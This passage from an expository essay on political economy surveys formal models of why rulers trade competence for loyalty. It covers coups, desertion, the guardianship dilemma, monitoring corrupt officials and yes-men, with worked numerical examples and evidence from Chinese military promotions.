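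In our example, the able follower has a 25% chance of winning after bad news, so he needs a bonus of 120 to stay. After good news, a bonus of about 32 would keep him, but the ruler has promised 120 and must pay it if they win. With a 60% chance of winning overall, the bonus costs her 72 on average, which is 42 more than his outside option of 30. Economists call this extra 42 an agency rent, meaning what a principal must give an agent beyond his next best alternative to keep him loyal. The ruler would not have to pay this rent to a loyalist, who would stay without a bonus.

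The able follower raises his leader's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, so paying him 72 makes sense only if she values winning at more than 720. If he could bind himself to stay, she would need to pay him only 30 on average, and hiring him would make sense whenever she valued winning at more than 300. Between 300 and 720, both leaders hire loyalists even though money could have kept the able followers. Dessein and Garicano prove that such a range always exists. When the prize is large enough, both leaders hire able people and pay what it takes to keep them.

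### What a leader's own loyalty can buy

A leader can also give an able follower a reason to stay by promising to rehire him for her next campaign if he does. Dessein and Garicano extend their model to repeated elections, in which a leader who loses may run again, so a follower who stands by her has a stake in her future campaigns as well as this one. They prove that if leaders are likely enough to run again and followers are patient enough, both leaders hire able followers in conditions where they would otherwise have hired loyalists.

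In our example, the able follower gets 25 from staying after bad news and 30 from leaving, so the prospect of another campaign needs to be worth only 5 to keep him. If he values the future as much as the present, we calculate that an 11% chance that she will run again and rehire him is enough. If leaving were worth 45, he would need a chance of about 38%.

The follower's abilities may later fade, or the next campaign may call for different skills. If the leader then drops him, other able people will expect the same treatment and leave her at the first bad news. To keep able followers loyal, she has to keep him even after he has become mediocre.

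So a ruler may have a court of mediocre old companions for either of two reasons. She may have picked them because they had nowhere else to go, or she may have picked them when they were the best available and kept her promise. Joe Biden's White House team included Ron Klain, who had advised his presidential campaigns in 1988 and 2008, and Mike Donilon, who had been with him since 1981. We cannot tell from their long service alone how able they were when he hired them, or whether he would have done better to replace them.

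### How desertion differs from treason

An able subordinate with a good outside option may work less hard for his ruler or leave openly while still hoping that she wins, whereas a bribed adviser gains only if she falls. We should therefore expect able subordinates to resign or work half-heartedly as a ruler's prospects worsen, and bribed advisers to give false reports. Officers who expect the army to survive a change of regime have a similar reason not to risk much for the present ruler.

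Lying and desertion also call for different remedies. A second adviser can expose a lie but can't stop a colleague from leaving. Leaders who fear desertion need a replacement who can take over quickly, and Dessein and Garicano rule this out by assuming that nobody can replace a follower who leaves during the campaign. With a reliable public forecast of the danger, a dictator wouldn't have to depend on her vizier's report, so an enemy would gain nothing by paying him to lie. In an election, able followers could use the same forecast to decide when to leave.

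A ruler can also make her subordinates' alternatives worse. If she involves the able minister from our first example in crimes that her successor would not forgive, his chance of a later post might drop from 80% to 20%, and he would fight for her as hard as the dull one. Dessein and Garicano discuss the milder case of career politicians, whose skills and contacts are worth little outside politics. Able people may avoid such careers. Shorter campaigns would give followers less time to see defeat coming, but voters would also learn less about the candidates. Proportional elections would make defeat less harmful, because a party that does badly may still join a coalition.

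Able people can stay on a losing side because they believe in its cause, which is loyalty by disposition. But a more ideological platform wins fewer votes. In Dessein and Garicano's model, a leader who fears desertion can run on an ideological platform with able believers or on a moderate one with mediocre loyalists, and she chooses whichever hurts her chances less.

An earlier version of Dessein and Garicano's work, *Loyalty in Tournaments* (2023), adds the danger that a follower will challenge the leader for her position. A leader well ahead of her outside rivals then has most to fear from her own team, so she hires less able people. If she feared only desertion, the same lead would let her hire the most able.

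## What changes when the agent can seize power?

An agent who can seize power himself stands to gain the whole office, whereas a bribed adviser helps someone else take it and an able follower who deserts looks for another employer. The agent's loyalty then depends on his chances of succeeding in a coup and on how much the office would be worth if he held it, and both may rise with his ability.

Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja model this problem in *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, presented in January 2026 at the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics' conference session *Models of Autocracy* (2026). A ruler meets a potential deputy, whose competence is random, and decides whether to appoint him. If she does, he may later attempt a palace or military coup. If it succeeds, he becomes the ruler and has to decide whether to appoint a deputy of his own.

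### What the throne is worth to the agent

An able agent produces more income for the ruler but is also a greater threat to her. Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja add that he has more to gain from a coup, because he would be better at preventing later coups and so would probably hold power longer than a less able agent.

The ruler has to make loyalty worthwhile for the agent, but no court will enforce her promises. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo, 2025) treats the arrangement as a relational contract, meaning a bargain that each side keeps because of how the other would respond to a breach. An agent whose ruler cheats him can attempt a coup. This may be his only way out, since she may treat resignation as betrayal and imprison or kill him. His strength makes him dangerous, but it also makes her promises easier to believe, because she knows he could retaliate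 if she broke them.

A small example of our own shows how these effects combine. Score ability from 1 to 10, and let a be the agent's score and r the ruler's. His work brings her 10a. If he attempts a coup, he wins with probability a/(a+r) and gets nothing if he loses. The throne would be worth 20 + 14a to him. Anyone who held it would get the 20, perhaps from oil, and an abler man would get more on top because he would keep it longer. To make loyalty as good as a coup, she must pay him

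a(20 + 14a)/(a + r).

If he has no other job to go to, all of this is agency rent. Having him is worth the price only if it is less than the 10a he brings in, which simplifies to

a < 2.5r − 5.

The table gives the ruler's gain from each agent after she has paid for his loyalty.

| Ruler's ability | Dull agent (2) | Able agent (6) | Brilliant agent (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −18 | −33 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | −14 |
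| 8 | 10 | 15 | 11 |

The weakest ruler loses by hiring anyone, because even the dull agent has a 50% chance of overthrowing her. The ruler with a score of 4 gains by hiring the dull agent but loses by hiring the able one. The ruler with a score of 8 gains by hiring any of them and gains most from the able one.

All the rulers become more cautious when the throne is worth more. If it were worth 50 instead of 20 to whoever held it, the ruler with a score of 4 would rule alone, and the one with a score of 8 would prefer the dull agent to the able one.

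The ruler's choice depends heavily on the throne being worth more to an abler agent. If it were worth 104 to everyone, as it is to the able agent in the table, the brilliant agent would bring the ruler with a score of 8 a gain of 42, and she would want the ablest person she could find. In this example, an agent's chance of winning a coup rises more slowly with ability than his output does, so hiring a brilliant agent is worth the risk unless he would also keep the throne for longer. A different rule for who wins coups could change that.

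### Amin, Molotov and Atatürk

Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja reach three similar results in their full model, which Gehlbach names after historical regimes. Under the "Idi Amin Principle", an incompetent ruler whose office is lucrative is likely to rule alone, because he would have to share too much to keep a deputy loyal. Amin ruled Uganda for eight years without a regular right-hand man and often served as his own minister of defence.

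Most rulers who do take on an agent choose one of middling ability, because a dull agent adds little and a brilliant one costs too much to keep loyal. Gehlbach calls this the "Molotov Principle", after Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's right-hand man. Leon Trotsky called Molotov "mediocrity personified". Gehlbach thinks this is too harsh, though he agrees that Molotov was not Trotsky's equal as a strategist or speaker.

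More capable rulers are willing to accept more capable agents, a result Gehlbach calls the "Atatürk Principle". Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his fifteen years in power on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and military strategist who later succeeded him as president of Turkey. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as rare, because a capable ruler also needs the right person to be available at the right time.

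The three regimes illustrate the theory but do little to test it. Stalin defeated Trotsky and his other rivals for power, so he was hardly a weak ruler, and the theory might lead us to expect a more brilliant deputy than Molotov. Molotov could still fit the theory if the Soviet leadership was more worth seizing than the Turkish presidency, or if nobody more suitable was available. But if we accept either explanation, a brilliant deputy could have fit the theory just as easily. Able rulers might also have able deputies for simpler reasons, such as talented rulers being better judges of talent.

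### The guardianship dilemma

An agent who commands an army strong enough to protect a ruler may also be able to remove her. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Idi Amin commanded Uganda's army under President Milton Obote, who came to fear him and demoted him. Amin overthrew Obote in 1971.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, describe the older view, which they trace to Samuel Huntington and Peter Feaver among others. A ruler can build a strong army and risk a coup, or keep the army weak and risk defeat. The graver the outside threat, the more willing she is to risk a coup by accepting able generals, even though the threat doesn't make them any more trustworthy. Caitlin Talmadge, for example, argued in 2013 that a large external threat can outweigh a ruler's fear of a coup and turn her attention to competence. If so, the ruler should go back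 to mediocre loyalists when the threat has passed.

Some rulers deliberately keep their armies weak, as Muammar Qaddafi did in Libya after taking power in a coup himself. A few countries, such as Costa Rica, have no army at all. Both choices are easier for a country whose enemies are not too dangerous.

Michael Desch disagreed with the older view in 1999, arguing that civilians have the most control over their armies when the foreign threat is grave and the least when the main challenge is domestic. McMahon and Slantchev think he was right about the effect of a grave threat but did not explain why it makes soldiers obey.

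### Whoever takes the throne inherits the enemy

McMahon and Slantchev start from the observation that a country's enemies remain after a coup. Soldiers overthrew the government of Mali in March 2012, and the new rulers still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion. Syria had eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, and its relations with Israel stayed tense throughout. A general who wants to enjoy power must therefore defeat the ruler's guards and then the enemy.

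In their model, the ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. The army's strength, s, is the general's competence multiplied by those resources. The ruler's guards have strength 1, so a coup succeeds with probability s/(s+1). The enemy has strength T, and the army defeats it with probability s/(s+T). A general who loses to either gets nothing.

Holding the throne is worth 1. Serving the ruler is worth b, which depends on how well the general's social group does under the present regime, and attempting a coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. He is loyal if

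b·s/(s+T) ≥ (s/(s+1))·(s/(s+T)) − c.

The left side is what the general can expect from obeying, and the right side is what he can expect from a coup. With b = 0.25 and c = 0.3, the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their illustrations, and an army of strength 3, we calculate that his choice depends on the enemy as follows.

| Strength of the enemy T | Value of obeying | Value of a coup | What he does |
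|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Attempts a coup |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | Attempts a coup |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Stays loyal, though only just |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | Stays loyal |

A general who would overthrow the ruler in peacetime obeys her when the enemy is strong. A stronger enemy reduces the value of the throne and the value of serving the ruler in the same proportion, because the general has to defeat the enemy either way. But he loses a fixed 0.3 by staging a coup, so at some point the throne is no longer worth taking. If a coup involved no loss apart from the risk of failure, the enemy's strength would not affect his loyalty. The result is therefore weakest in countries where generals can stage coups easily and lose little by doing so.

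The Malian case fits the claim that new rulers inherit their predecessors' enemies, but it also shows that soldiers sometimes attempt a coup during a rebellion.

### Why a ruler might always want the ablest general

If the ruler knows how strong the enemy is, she can work out how much power her general would abuse and give him slightly less. Suppose his competence is 16 and hers is 1. When the enemy's strength is 1, she would like an army with a strength of 3, but she can trust him with only 2.2. This lowers her chance of defeating the enemy from 75% to 69%. When the enemy's strength is 4, she wants an army with a strength of 4 and could trust him with almost 4.5, so she gives him the full 4, but her chance of survival is only 50%.

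In this version of the model, no coups occur, and the ruler always picks the most competent general available. Competence and resources are both assumed to strengthen the army equally for war and for a coup. Resources cost her money, while competence is free. To build an army with a strength of 3, she needs about 0.19 units of resources with a general whose competence is 16, and 0.75 units with one whose competence is 4. The two armies are equally dangerous to her, so she should hire the better general and save the money. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the choice between competence and loyalty is a false one. They support this with the careers of Saddam Hussein's generals, most of whom kept their posts or won promotion after the war with Iran.

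She can also choose her general from a group that does well under her rule. If b rises from 0.25 to 0.45 and the enemy's strength is 1, the strength of the army she can safely give him rises from 2.2 to about 4.5, which is larger than the army she wants. McMahon and Slantchev note that Syria gave its advanced T-72 tanks first to the units closest to President Assad's regime, and that officers from his own Alawite community led those units. Favouring such a group doesn't require hiring worse officers if the group contains able people.

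McMahon and Slantchev's argument works only if the ruler can cancel out a general's ability by cutting his budget. She can keep a brilliant general short of tanks, but she cannot take away his knowledge, and in Egorov and Sonin's model knowledge makes an able vizier easier to bribe. A general who seizes the throne will also set his own budget from then on. McMahon and Slantchev's model leaves this out because it ends after one battle with the enemy, which the usurper fights with the few troops the ruler had allowed him. Over a longer reign, his ability would help him keep power, which is why the ruler in Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja's model fears ability.

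### When only the general knows how strong the enemy is

Coups do happen, and McMahon and Slantchev explain them by assuming that the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. This is a natural assumption, since armies specialise in judging threats. The ruler then has to decide how strong to make the army without knowing how strong an enemy it will face.

Suppose the enemy's strength is either 1 or 4. The ruler can give the general only as much power as she could trust him with against the weak enemy. He will then be loyal in either case, but if the enemy is strong, she has a 35% chance of survival instead of 50%. Or she can prepare for the strong enemy by giving him an army of strength about 3.8. If the enemy is then weak, the general attempts a coup and wins 79% of the time. Even if the coup fails, she has to face the enemy without him, so by our calculation she keeps power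 only about 4% of the time.

With these numbers, a coup is so much worse for the ruler than being underprepared that she prepares for the strong enemy only when she is about 96% sure it is coming. If her beliefs are right on average, she will face a coup in at most one case in 25. More often, her army will be loyal but too weak. The model explains how a coup can happen, but in this example most of the harm comes from the ruler being afraid to strengthen her army.

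McMahon and Slantchev argue that disagreements about the enemy are most likely in a long peace, when all threats are hypothetical, and least likely in a long war, so they expect most coups to happen in peacetime. They report that Piplani and Talmadge (2015) found coups to be less likely when a country is at war, and that Arbatli and Arbatli (2014) found the same for international crises. Both results fit the model, but they also have other explanations. An army at the front has fewer opportunities for a coup, and a crisis may rally people around the government.

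### An army that stands aside

A general can bring down a ruler without a coup by keeping his troops in barracks when crowds or rebels march on the capital. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, builds a model in which the army can betray a dictator either by staging a coup or by refusing to defend her. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. Their officers therefore have little reason to fight for the ruler, even if they would never plot against her.

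The reasoning is like that of the able minister who expects the next government to employ him. Suppose officers' posts are worth 100 to them under the present ruler, and the danger and effort of fighting for her are equivalent to losing 10. A competent army would defeat the uprising 60% of the time and an incompetent one 30%. Officers who fight and lose get nothing. If the officers stand aside, the ruler falls. A moderate movement would then keep a competent army, whose officers' posts would be worth 80 to them, but would dissolve most of an incompetent one, whose officers could expect only 10. A radical movement would get rid of all the officers in either army.

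| Movement | Army | Value of fighting | Value of standing aside | Ruler's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Competent | 50 | 80 | 0% |
| Moderate | Incompetent | 20 | 10 | 30% |
| Radical | Competent | 50 | 0 | 60% |
| Radical | Incompetent | 20 | 0 | 30% |

In this example, a ruler who expects a moderate uprising is better off with the incompetent army, because only that army will fight. She wants the competent army only if she expects a radical uprising. Paine likewise finds that rulers prioritize competence in narrow circumstances, when the outsiders are radical enough to threaten everyone in the regime's elite.

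A stronger moderate movement makes her position worse. If the competent army could win only 40% of the time, fighting would be worth 30 to its officers instead of 50, and they would have even more reason to stand aside. An opposition also has a good reason to look moderate, because it may not have to fight competent officers who believe they will keep their posts.

In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine describe an exception. In regimes that began as rebellions, leaders ease the dilemma by sharing power with commanders they have long fought beside.

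### How a crisis makes a lieutenant powerful

So far, the agent has had only the power that the ruler gives him. In *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, Shih, Zhang and Liu let a lieutenant build up his own power by solving the regime's crises. With each one, he learns how the institutions under him work, puts his own followers in key posts and shows other senior people that he could do the ruler's job.

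In a model by Shih and colleagues, a dictator faces mild and severe crises that call for different skills, some of which only a lieutenant can supply. A lieutenant of modest skill can handle a mild crisis, but a severe one will destroy the regime unless he is highly skilled. Only he knows how skilled he is until he has dealt with a crisis, and the dictator purges him as soon as he turns out to be mediocre. Shih and colleagues find that she will always prefer a competent lieutenant if the threats are existential and she can purge him.

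Purging a competent lieutenant is harder. If the ruler removes him, she may not find anyone as skilled before the next severe crisis. When he has solved only a few crises in a row, he is too weak to overthrow her. After one more crisis, neither can be sure who would win a struggle, and after another he would certainly win. While the outcome is uncertain, both may decide to strike, which can cause a civil war.

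A dictator and a lieutenant strong enough to overthrow her can still coexist peacefully. He may leave her in power because he will need her skills in some future crisis, and if she understands this, she has no reason to purge him. Shih and colleagues find that such a regime can be quite stable even with few institutional guarantees. McMahon and Slantchev's model cannot produce this result because its ruler and general face only one enemy.

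Solving a crisis may also remove the lieutenant's reason to stay loyal. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that if a serious threat suddenly ended, the ruler would face a strong army that no longer had an enemy to fear, so she might prefer to keep a foreign quarrel going.

### Why the models disagree about danger

| Model | What the agent can do | What competence changes | When the ruler accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
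| Egorov and Sonin | Take a bribe to hide a threat | How well he knows when betrayal is safe | When the enemy has little to offer and false alarms are expensive |
| Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja | Seize the throne | His output, his threat to the ruler and his gain from a coup | When the ruler is able and her office is not too rich |
| Older view of the guardianship dilemma | Seize the throne | The army's strength against both the enemy and the ruler | When the outside threat is grave |
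| McMahon and Slantchev | Seize the throne, then face the enemy | The strength of an army with given resources | Always, though she may limit his resources |
| Paine | Seize the throne or refuse to defend the ruler | Also whether the army survives a change of regime | When outsiders would destroy the whole elite |
| Shih and colleagues | Build up power by solving crises, then seize the throne | Whether the regime survives a severe crisis | When crises are existential and she can purge him |

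These models differ on the effects of danger largely because they assume different things about what happens to the agent if the enemy wins. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the enemy pays the agent, so a richer enemy leads the ruler to choose a less able adviser. In McMahon and Slantchev's, the general is left with nothing if the enemy wins, so a stronger enemy makes him more loyal. In Paine's, the enemy might keep the army on, in which case a competent army has little reason to resist. Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja don't include an outside enemy, so their results concern only the danger from the agent.

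McMahon and Slantchev's result therefore covers a narrower set of threats than they suggest. They intend it to apply to any threat from outside the government, foreign or domestic, but every enemy in their model is as bad for the general as the radical movements in Paine's, and the general cannot stand aside. When the enemy would destroy the army along with the ruler, both models predict that a competent army will defend her. Their predictions differ when the threat is a moderate opposition, or a foreign power that would replace only the ruler and keep her officers.

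Coups are rarer in wartime, but that finding does not settle this disagreement, because a count of coups may miss cases where the army lets the ruler fall without a fight. A better test would compare uprisings of similar strength whose leaders promised the army different treatment. If Paine is right, competent armies should desert the ruler more often when the opposition has credibly offered to keep them in place. If the strength of the threat is what matters, the offer should make little difference.

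## Are more competent agents harder to monitor?

A ruler can deter betrayal by paying an agent well and threatening to dismiss him, but the threat works only if she has a fair chance of finding out what he did. If able agents are better at hiding betrayal, she will have to pay them more to keep them loyal, even if they command no army and have no better job to go to.

### What it costs to keep an agent honest

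Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government can stop the people who enforce its laws from taking bribes. One of their remedies is to monitor enforcers and pay them enough to make honesty attractive.

Suppose a minister can gain G by cheating. The ruler catches him with probability d, and he then loses both the gain and his wage w. We count w as the amount above what he could earn elsewhere, so all of it is agency rent. If he is honest, he gets w for certain. If he cheats, he gets w + G with probability 1−d and nothing otherwise. He therefore stays honest if w is at least (1−d)(w + G), which simplifies to

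w ≥ (1−d)G/d.

| Chance of catching him d | Wage needed if he can gain 10 | Wage needed if he can gain 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 190 | 380 |

If competence only makes the minister harder to catch, the necessary wage rises from 10 in the top row to 190 in the bottom row. If a competent minister can also gain twice as much by cheating, it rises to 380.

A ruler would often rather tolerate the cheating. If the minister steals 10 a year, d is 0.05, and she recovers the money whenever she catches him, his thefts cost her 9.5 a year on average. She would not pay 190 a year to prevent that. Such a wage makes sense only when betrayal harms her far more than it benefits the agent, as when a guard opens the palace gate for a small bribe.

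She can save money by paying the rent once, as a pension. Becker and Stigler also let the wage change over an enforcer's career. In our example, ignoring interest, a pension of 190 deters the minister from stealing in any year before he retires, because he would lose it if she caught him. This works only if he believes she will pay it. The pension costs less than the thefts it prevents if he serves for more than 1/d years, which is 2 years when d is 0.5 and 20 years when d is 0.05.

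### Do able officials hide more?

Some evidence that more competent agents are harder to monitor comes from Guatemala. In *Bureaucratic Capacity and Political Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Romero (2025) studied 54,623 contracts that municipalities awarded between 2013 and 2019, along with 21,631 ties between firms and politicians. He found that where the bureaucracy was more capable, well-connected firms were more likely to win contracts through less competitive processes. He argues that when politicians control the bureaucracy, skilled officials protect favoured firms from competition using complex methods that are unlikely to be detected.

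Romero attributes the pattern to the low risk of detection, but there could be other explanations. For example, politicians who want to favour certain firms might hire more capable officials. The officials in his account may also be quite loyal to the politicians above them, since the victim is the public. His findings suggest that ability helps officials deceive outsiders, not that it makes them disloyal to their superiors.

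Competence looks more benign in the United States. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* that more competent federal offices have fewer delays, cost overruns and renegotiations in their contracts. But delays are easy to measure, and corruption is harder to detect because a rigged tender can look like an ordinary one, so an office with few delays could still be corrupt.

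Capable officials may also evade oversight to do their jobs. Rich (2022), in *Outsourcing Bureaucracy to Evade Accountability*, argues that rules meant to reduce corruption can hinder capable agencies, and that public servants outsource work to get around those rules. A ruler who noticed this might think dedicated officials were disloyal.

### Why incompetent officials can be harder to control

Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, find that incompetent officials have less incentive to obey the law than competent ones. *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, also by Huber and McCarty, explains that politicians can punish an official only for what happens, because they cannot see what he was trying to do. An official who tries to obey may break the law by mistake, and one who tries to disobey may comply by accident. Some AI systems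 write out their reasoning, which may give overseers a partial view of what the system is trying to do.

In their model, a law sets the lowest and highest outcomes that an official may bring about. The official chooses an outcome to aim for, but the actual outcome differs from it by a random error, which tends to be larger if he is less competent.

To see why errors weaken the law, suppose the ruler's ideal tax is 0, measured from some agreed level, and the official's is 10 cartloads higher. Aiming x cartloads below his own ideal makes the official worse off by x². If the tax ends up above the legal maximum, his expected penalty is 40, allowing for the chance that nobody notices. The official's errors can be as large as M in either direction, and small errors are more likely than large ones.

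Aiming one cartload lower reduces his chance of breaking the law by at most about 1/M. If M is 5, that is 20 percentage points, which saves him 8 in expected penalties. If M is 20, it is 5 points, which saves him 2. Once he has lowered his aim by x cartloads, lowering it further costs him 2x per cartload, so he will lower it by at most 4 cartloads when M is 5 and 1 when M is 20.

| Largest possible error M | Lowest tax the ruler can get him to aim for | Ruler's expected squared loss |
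|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 40 |
| 10 | 8 | 81 |
| 20 | 9 | 148 |

In the last row, the errors themselves account for 67 of the ruler's loss and the official's choice of aim accounts for 81. A more competent official with the same aims would reduce both. Huber and McCarty conclude that politicians should always prefer capable officials, even ones who disagree with them. A Democratic legislature, for example, should prefer capable Republican officials to incapable Republican ones.

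Harsher penalties do less to control incompetent officials than competent ones. Doubling the expected penalty to 80 would lower the official's aim from 8 to 6 when M is 10, but only from 9 to 8 when M is 20. Better courts therefore achieve less if officials cannot control what happens, which may help to explain a finding in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* that politicians in countries with weak bureaucracies have little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or the courts.

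Huber and McCarty also expect politicians to pass more laws when officials are more capable. In the decade before the 1883 civil service reform, Congress averaged about 240 changes to the US legal code per two-year term. By 1920, when the reform covered 80% of federal workers, the average had risen above 1,300. They do not treat this as hard evidence of cause and effect, and a count of laws does not measure whether officials obeyed them.

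### When a ruler can judge the results

Huber and McCarty's model and Egorov and Sonin's define competence differently. Huber and McCarty's able official carries out actions reliably but knows no more than the politicians, while Egorov and Sonin's able vizier knows things that his ruler does not. Huber and McCarty acknowledge that officials often know more than politicians, and suggest studying how expertise and reliability interact.

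We can put both kinds of competence into the deterrence condition. Let f be the probability that the ruler punishes an honest minister because his mistakes look like cheating. Honesty is then worth only (1−f)w to him, and the wage needed to keep him honest becomes

w ≥ (1−d)G/(d−f).

If f is as large as d, no wage is high enough, because he is just as likely to lose his job if he is honest. The table gives the wages when he can gain 10 by cheating.

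| Minister | Chance of punishment if he cheats d | Chance of punishment if he is honest f | Wage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50 |
| Able, and the ruler can judge his results | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Able, and the ruler cannot judge his results | 0.05 | 0 | 190 |

With these numbers, the able minister is cheaper to keep honest than the mediocre one as long as the ruler would catch him cheating at least 17% of the time. She might manage this if he builds bridges, because a competent builder has few excuses when a bridge collapses, but she is less likely to if he reports on distant harvests or secret plots and she has no other source of information.

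A ruler who can never catch her agents may still gain from their competence if they would lose a lot from her fall. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) models a security service whose officers can steal from its budget without risking punishment by the ruler, but lose part of what they stole if she falls.

Suppose the budget is 80, and the officers would lose 80% of what they steal if the ruler fell. Each unit spent on protection raises her chance of survival by 1 percentage point if the officers are highly competent and by half a point if they are less competent. By Dragu and Gieczewski's formula, highly competent officers spend 27.5 on protection and less competent ones spend 15. The ruler's chance of survival is therefore 27.5% with highly competent officers and 7.5% with less competent ones. Competent officers steal less because protection does more to keep their stolen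 money safe.

If the officers would lose only half their takings, neither group would spend anything on protection. Competent officers may therefore be no better for the ruler if they are also better at moving money abroad. She may not discover the problem until she needs them, because a large security budget can hide a lot of theft. East Germany had the world's largest secret police force relative to its population, but when its leaders ordered mass arrests in October 1989, local offices ignored the order.

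### Setting agents to watch one another

A ruler who cannot judge her minister's work can hire an inspector who can. Suppose the inspector raises the chance of catching a dishonest minister from 0.2 to 0.5. The wage needed to keep the minister honest then falls from 40 to 10, so the ruler gains if the inspector costs less than 30.

But the minister may bribe the inspector. If the inspector catches him, the minister stands to lose his wage of 10 and his gain of 10, so he would pay up to 20 for silence. Jean Tirole modelled this kind of collusion in 1986 with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor can hide evidence about the worker but cannot invent it. To prevent a bribe, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it. She can reduce this payment by giving the worker less to gain from hiding the truth.

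In our example, the ruler would have to offer the inspector 20 for each report. If the minister were honest, the ruler would pay nothing, because the inspector would have nothing to report. But an inspector who depends on these rewards would earn nothing if he deterred all cheating. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* points out that an authority that pays enforcers for each detection may be unable to get them to monitor intensively, because they expect strong deterrence to reduce their income.

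The inspector might also invent evidence, which Tirole's model rules out. If the ruler punishes honest ministers 40% of the time because of false reports, the wage needed to keep a minister honest rises to 50, which is more than she would pay without an inspector. She also needs an inspector competent enough to understand the minister's work, so she may end up depending on two people she cannot check.

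### A free press as a monitor

A ruler can learn from newspapers what her officials would rather she didn't know, but so can her citizens. Egorov and Sonin describe this as part of a dictator's informational dilemma. Citizens may learn that she is corrupt or incompetent, and that others are willing to challenge her.

In a 2009 model by Egorov, Sonin and Sergei Guriev, a dictator with few natural resources allows some media freedom because she needs to give her bureaucrats good incentives. A dictator with plenty of oil can tolerate worse government. Suppose a free press makes officials work harder and raises tax revenue from 60 to 80, but reduces the dictator's chance of survival from 90% to 80%. If her oil brings in R and she loses everything when she falls, her expected revenue is 0.8(R + 80) with a free press and 0.9(R + 60) without one. She does better with a free press only if R is below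 100.

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom, and found no such pattern in democracies. This fits their model, but oil money also pays for police and propaganda, so oil-rich dictators may censor more because they can more easily afford to.

A dictator who censors the press can turn to her secret services for information, but Egorov and Sonin point out that she then has to share power and rents with them. Gehlbach and colleagues cite work by Peter Lorentzen showing that regimes can also benefit from limited local protests, which provide information that is hard to get without free media or competitive elections. Without such sources, a ruler can badly misjudge her position. In December 1989, the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass meeting to show how much support he had, and was visibly surprised by the crowd's anger.

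### Why subordinates repeat their superior's opinion

A ruler who can check a report only against her own opinion may teach her advisers to repeat that opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that this can happen without any plot or bribe. The economist Robin Hanson describes the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. A boss wants an employee to work hard at estimating some number, and has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, she can reward him only for how close his estimate comes to hers. This gives him a reason to work hard, but also to guess what she thinks.

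Suppose a minister's survey puts the right tax at 40, and he has heard a rumour that the ruler favours 60. The survey's error has a variance of 4, the error in the ruler's own view has a variance of 16, and the error in the rumour about her view has a variance of 20. If he has no other information, his best estimate of the right tax is 42. But his best estimate of her view is 50, so he reports 50. She cannot undo the distortion because she doesn't know what rumour he heard.

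Expertise does little to fix this problem. Even if the minister's survey were perfect, he would report about 49 when he knew the right figure was 40. Skill at judging what the ruler thinks makes the problem worse, because a minister who knew her view exactly would repeat her own figure of 60, and she would learn nothing.

Prendergast finds that firms may respond by giving up incentive pay. Workers then have no reason to distort their reports, but less reason to work hard. But Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. In our example, the ruler could ask the minister for the survey figure and the rumour separately, and reward him according to how close their average is to her own view. He would then gain nothing by lying about the survey. However, he could also lie about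 both figures without affecting his reward, as long as their average stayed the same, so a small bribe might be enough to corrupt him.

An adviser may also slant his advice because the principal can reject it. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who ranks projects as the principal does but ignores what she could gain by rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to her, he favours projects that look better to her, even if a different one would be better for both.

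Subordinates feel less pressure to agree with a superior if the truth will come out later. A ruler who eventually learns the size of the harvest can reward the minister whose forecast was closest, whatever the ruler believed at the time. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that yes-men are therefore mainly a problem for governments, because firms that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. But governments also get feedback when they lose a war or run out of grain, though it may come too late to change course.

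## Do real governments trade competence for loyalty?

The idea that rulers trade competence for loyalty combines three claims: rulers favour loyal people over able ones, government suffers as a result, and able people are more likely to betray their rulers. Researchers have tested the first two with personnel records from several governments. They know much less about the third, because betrayal is rare and plotters hide it.

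### Who wins promotion in China

In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Mattingly (2022) studied which senior officers in China's army became full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, a body of around 200 people that helps choose the country's top leaders. His main analysis covers 674 officers between 1978 and 2019, all of whom had at least reached a post such as deputy commander of a military region.

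Mattingly counts an officer as tied to a leader if they held posts in the same military region at the same time. When Xi Jinping governed Fujian province, for example, he regularly met the region's senior officers. In 2000 the province pledged to halve its workforce, but Xi promised the officers that the cuts would spare its defence forces. He later promoted Wang Jiaocheng, one of the officers he would have met there, to command another region.

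| Background | Chance of joining the Central Committee without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to a top leader | 21% | 41% |
| College or military academy training | 16% | 29% |
| Combat experience after 1949 | 19% | 50% |

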